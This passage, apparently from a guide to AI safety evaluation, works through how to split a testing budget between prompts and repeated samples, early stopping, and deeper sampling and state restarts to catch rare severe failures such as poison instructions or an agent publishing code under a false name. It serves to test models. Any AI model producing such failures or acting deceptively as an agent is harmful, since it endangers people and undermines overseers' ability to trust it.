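To choose the number of samples, let *c<sub>p</sub>* be the cost of adding a prompt, including the work of writing and checking it, and *c<sub>s</sub>* the cost of one answer, including judging. A test with *n* prompts and *k* samples for each costs n(c<sub>p</sub> + kc<sub>s</sub>). The variance of the estimated mean, given earlier, is (σ<sub>b</sub>² + σ<sub>w</sub>²/k)/n. For a fixed budget, the best *k* makes the product of the cost per prompt and the variance per prompt as small as possible:

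$$(c_p+kc_s)\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right)=c_p\sigma_b^2+c_s\sigma_w^2+kc_s\sigma_b^2+\frac{c_p\sigma_w^2}{k}$$

Only the last two terms depend on *k*. One rises with *k* and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_s}\times\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

In the invented test, σ<sub>w</sub>² is about 0.0081 and σ<sub>b</sub>² about 0.0113, so their ratio is 0.72. If a prompt costs $2 and an answer costs 1 cent, the cost ratio is 200 and the best *k* is √(200 × 0.72), or 12. The whole test costs $1,100. Here is what the same money would buy with other choices:

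| Samples per prompt | Prompts | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 547 | 0.60 points |
| 12 | 518 | 0.48 points |
| 20 | 500 | 0.48 points |
| 100 | 366 | 0.56 points |

The evaluator doesn't need to find the best *k* exactly, since 12 and 20 samples per prompt are almost equally good. One sample per prompt is noticeably worse, even though it allows more prompts. If the evaluator can take as many prompts as needed from a large public collection with no extra work, the formula gives a value below 1. It is then best to estimate the mean from one sample for each of as many prompts as possible, although the spread of p(x) can't be estimated this way.

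A small pilot can estimate the variances before the test. A pilot of fifty prompts with five samples each would cost $102.50 at these prices. Extra samples per prompt add no information for a model like A, whose answers to the same prompt never differ, but for a model like B they are as useful as extra prompts and much cheaper.

The formula also makes sense of the small numbers of runs in agent tests. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a run in AISI's latest test as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If a simulated network cost $25,000 to build and the two variances were equal, the best number of runs at $168 each would be 12, the number AISI used for GPT-6.2 Astra. (The building cost is invented.)

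Evaluators can also save money by stopping early on prompts whose results are already clear. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes optstop, a tool from AISI that keeps sampling where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. Pilditch reports that optstop removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs in a test of 200 items with ten runs each.

Stopping early would leave between 60 and 860 of the 2,000 runs. With only 60 runs, at least 140 of the 200 prompts would never be run. That may be fine for an average score, but it would miss a repeatable failure on any untested prompt. Pilditch designed the method to be more cautious with weak models, where rare successes matter most. Safety evaluators would want the same caution for strong models with rare failures, and should run every prompt at least once before letting the software stop.

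### Sampling more deeply for severe failures

The best *k* for estimating a mean is usually far too small for finding rare, severe failures. With 12 samples, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers has about a 1% chance of appearing. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 samples. Drawing that many for all 500 prompts in the example would cost $15,000, compared with $600 for 20 selected prompts.

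Sampling fewer prompts more often helps find severe failures only if those prompts are more likely to produce them. If a severe failure were equally likely on every prompt, 60,000 answers would have the same chance of revealing one whether they came from 20 prompts or 500. But a request for a cake recipe is much less likely to produce instructions for a poison than a question about toxic chemicals is. Suppose one of the 20 selected prompts has a one-in-1,000 chance of a severe failure per answer and no other prompt has any. Spreading 60,000 answers evenly over 500 prompts would sample that prompt 120 times, with an 11% chance of finding the failure. Spreading them over only the 20 would sample it 3,000 times, with a 95% chance.

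The results then depend heavily on which 20 prompts the evaluator chooses. Good candidates include prompts where a failure would do the most damage and those that produced partial compliance, a borderline judge score or a single failure in the main test. Including several wordings of each request also helps, since Angell and colleagues found that wording can change p(x) by several orders of magnitude. With an open model, an evaluator could use their importance-sampling method to pick the prompts with the highest estimated risk.

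If an evaluator selects some prompts for deeper sampling because they are risky, the report should leave their results out of the mean failure rate and put them in a separate table, with the reason for choosing each prompt and the number of samples. An evaluator with a strict budget could use most of it for the main test and reserve a fixed share, such as a third, for deeper sampling. The right share depends on how bad the worst failures would be, so it can't be calculated from a formula for the mean.

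Running an agent many times soon becomes unaffordable. At $168 per run, the 299 runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100 failure would cost about $50,000, and at $429 they would cost about $128,000. A cheaper approach is to save the state of a run just before a risky decision, such as whether to publish code under a false name, and restart from there many times. If each restart cost $2, 299 of them would cost about $600. The evaluator could use them to estimate the chance of failure once an agent reaches that point, but would have to multiply it by the chance of reaching that point to get the chance of failure per run.

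Restarts can only explore decisions that someone already suspects are dangerous. AISI built its September simulations partly from earlier incidents and found this useful, but Help Net Security quotes its warning that a full assessment "also requires spotting novel failures". So some of the budget has to go to complete runs on new tasks, even though each one uses far more of it than a restart.
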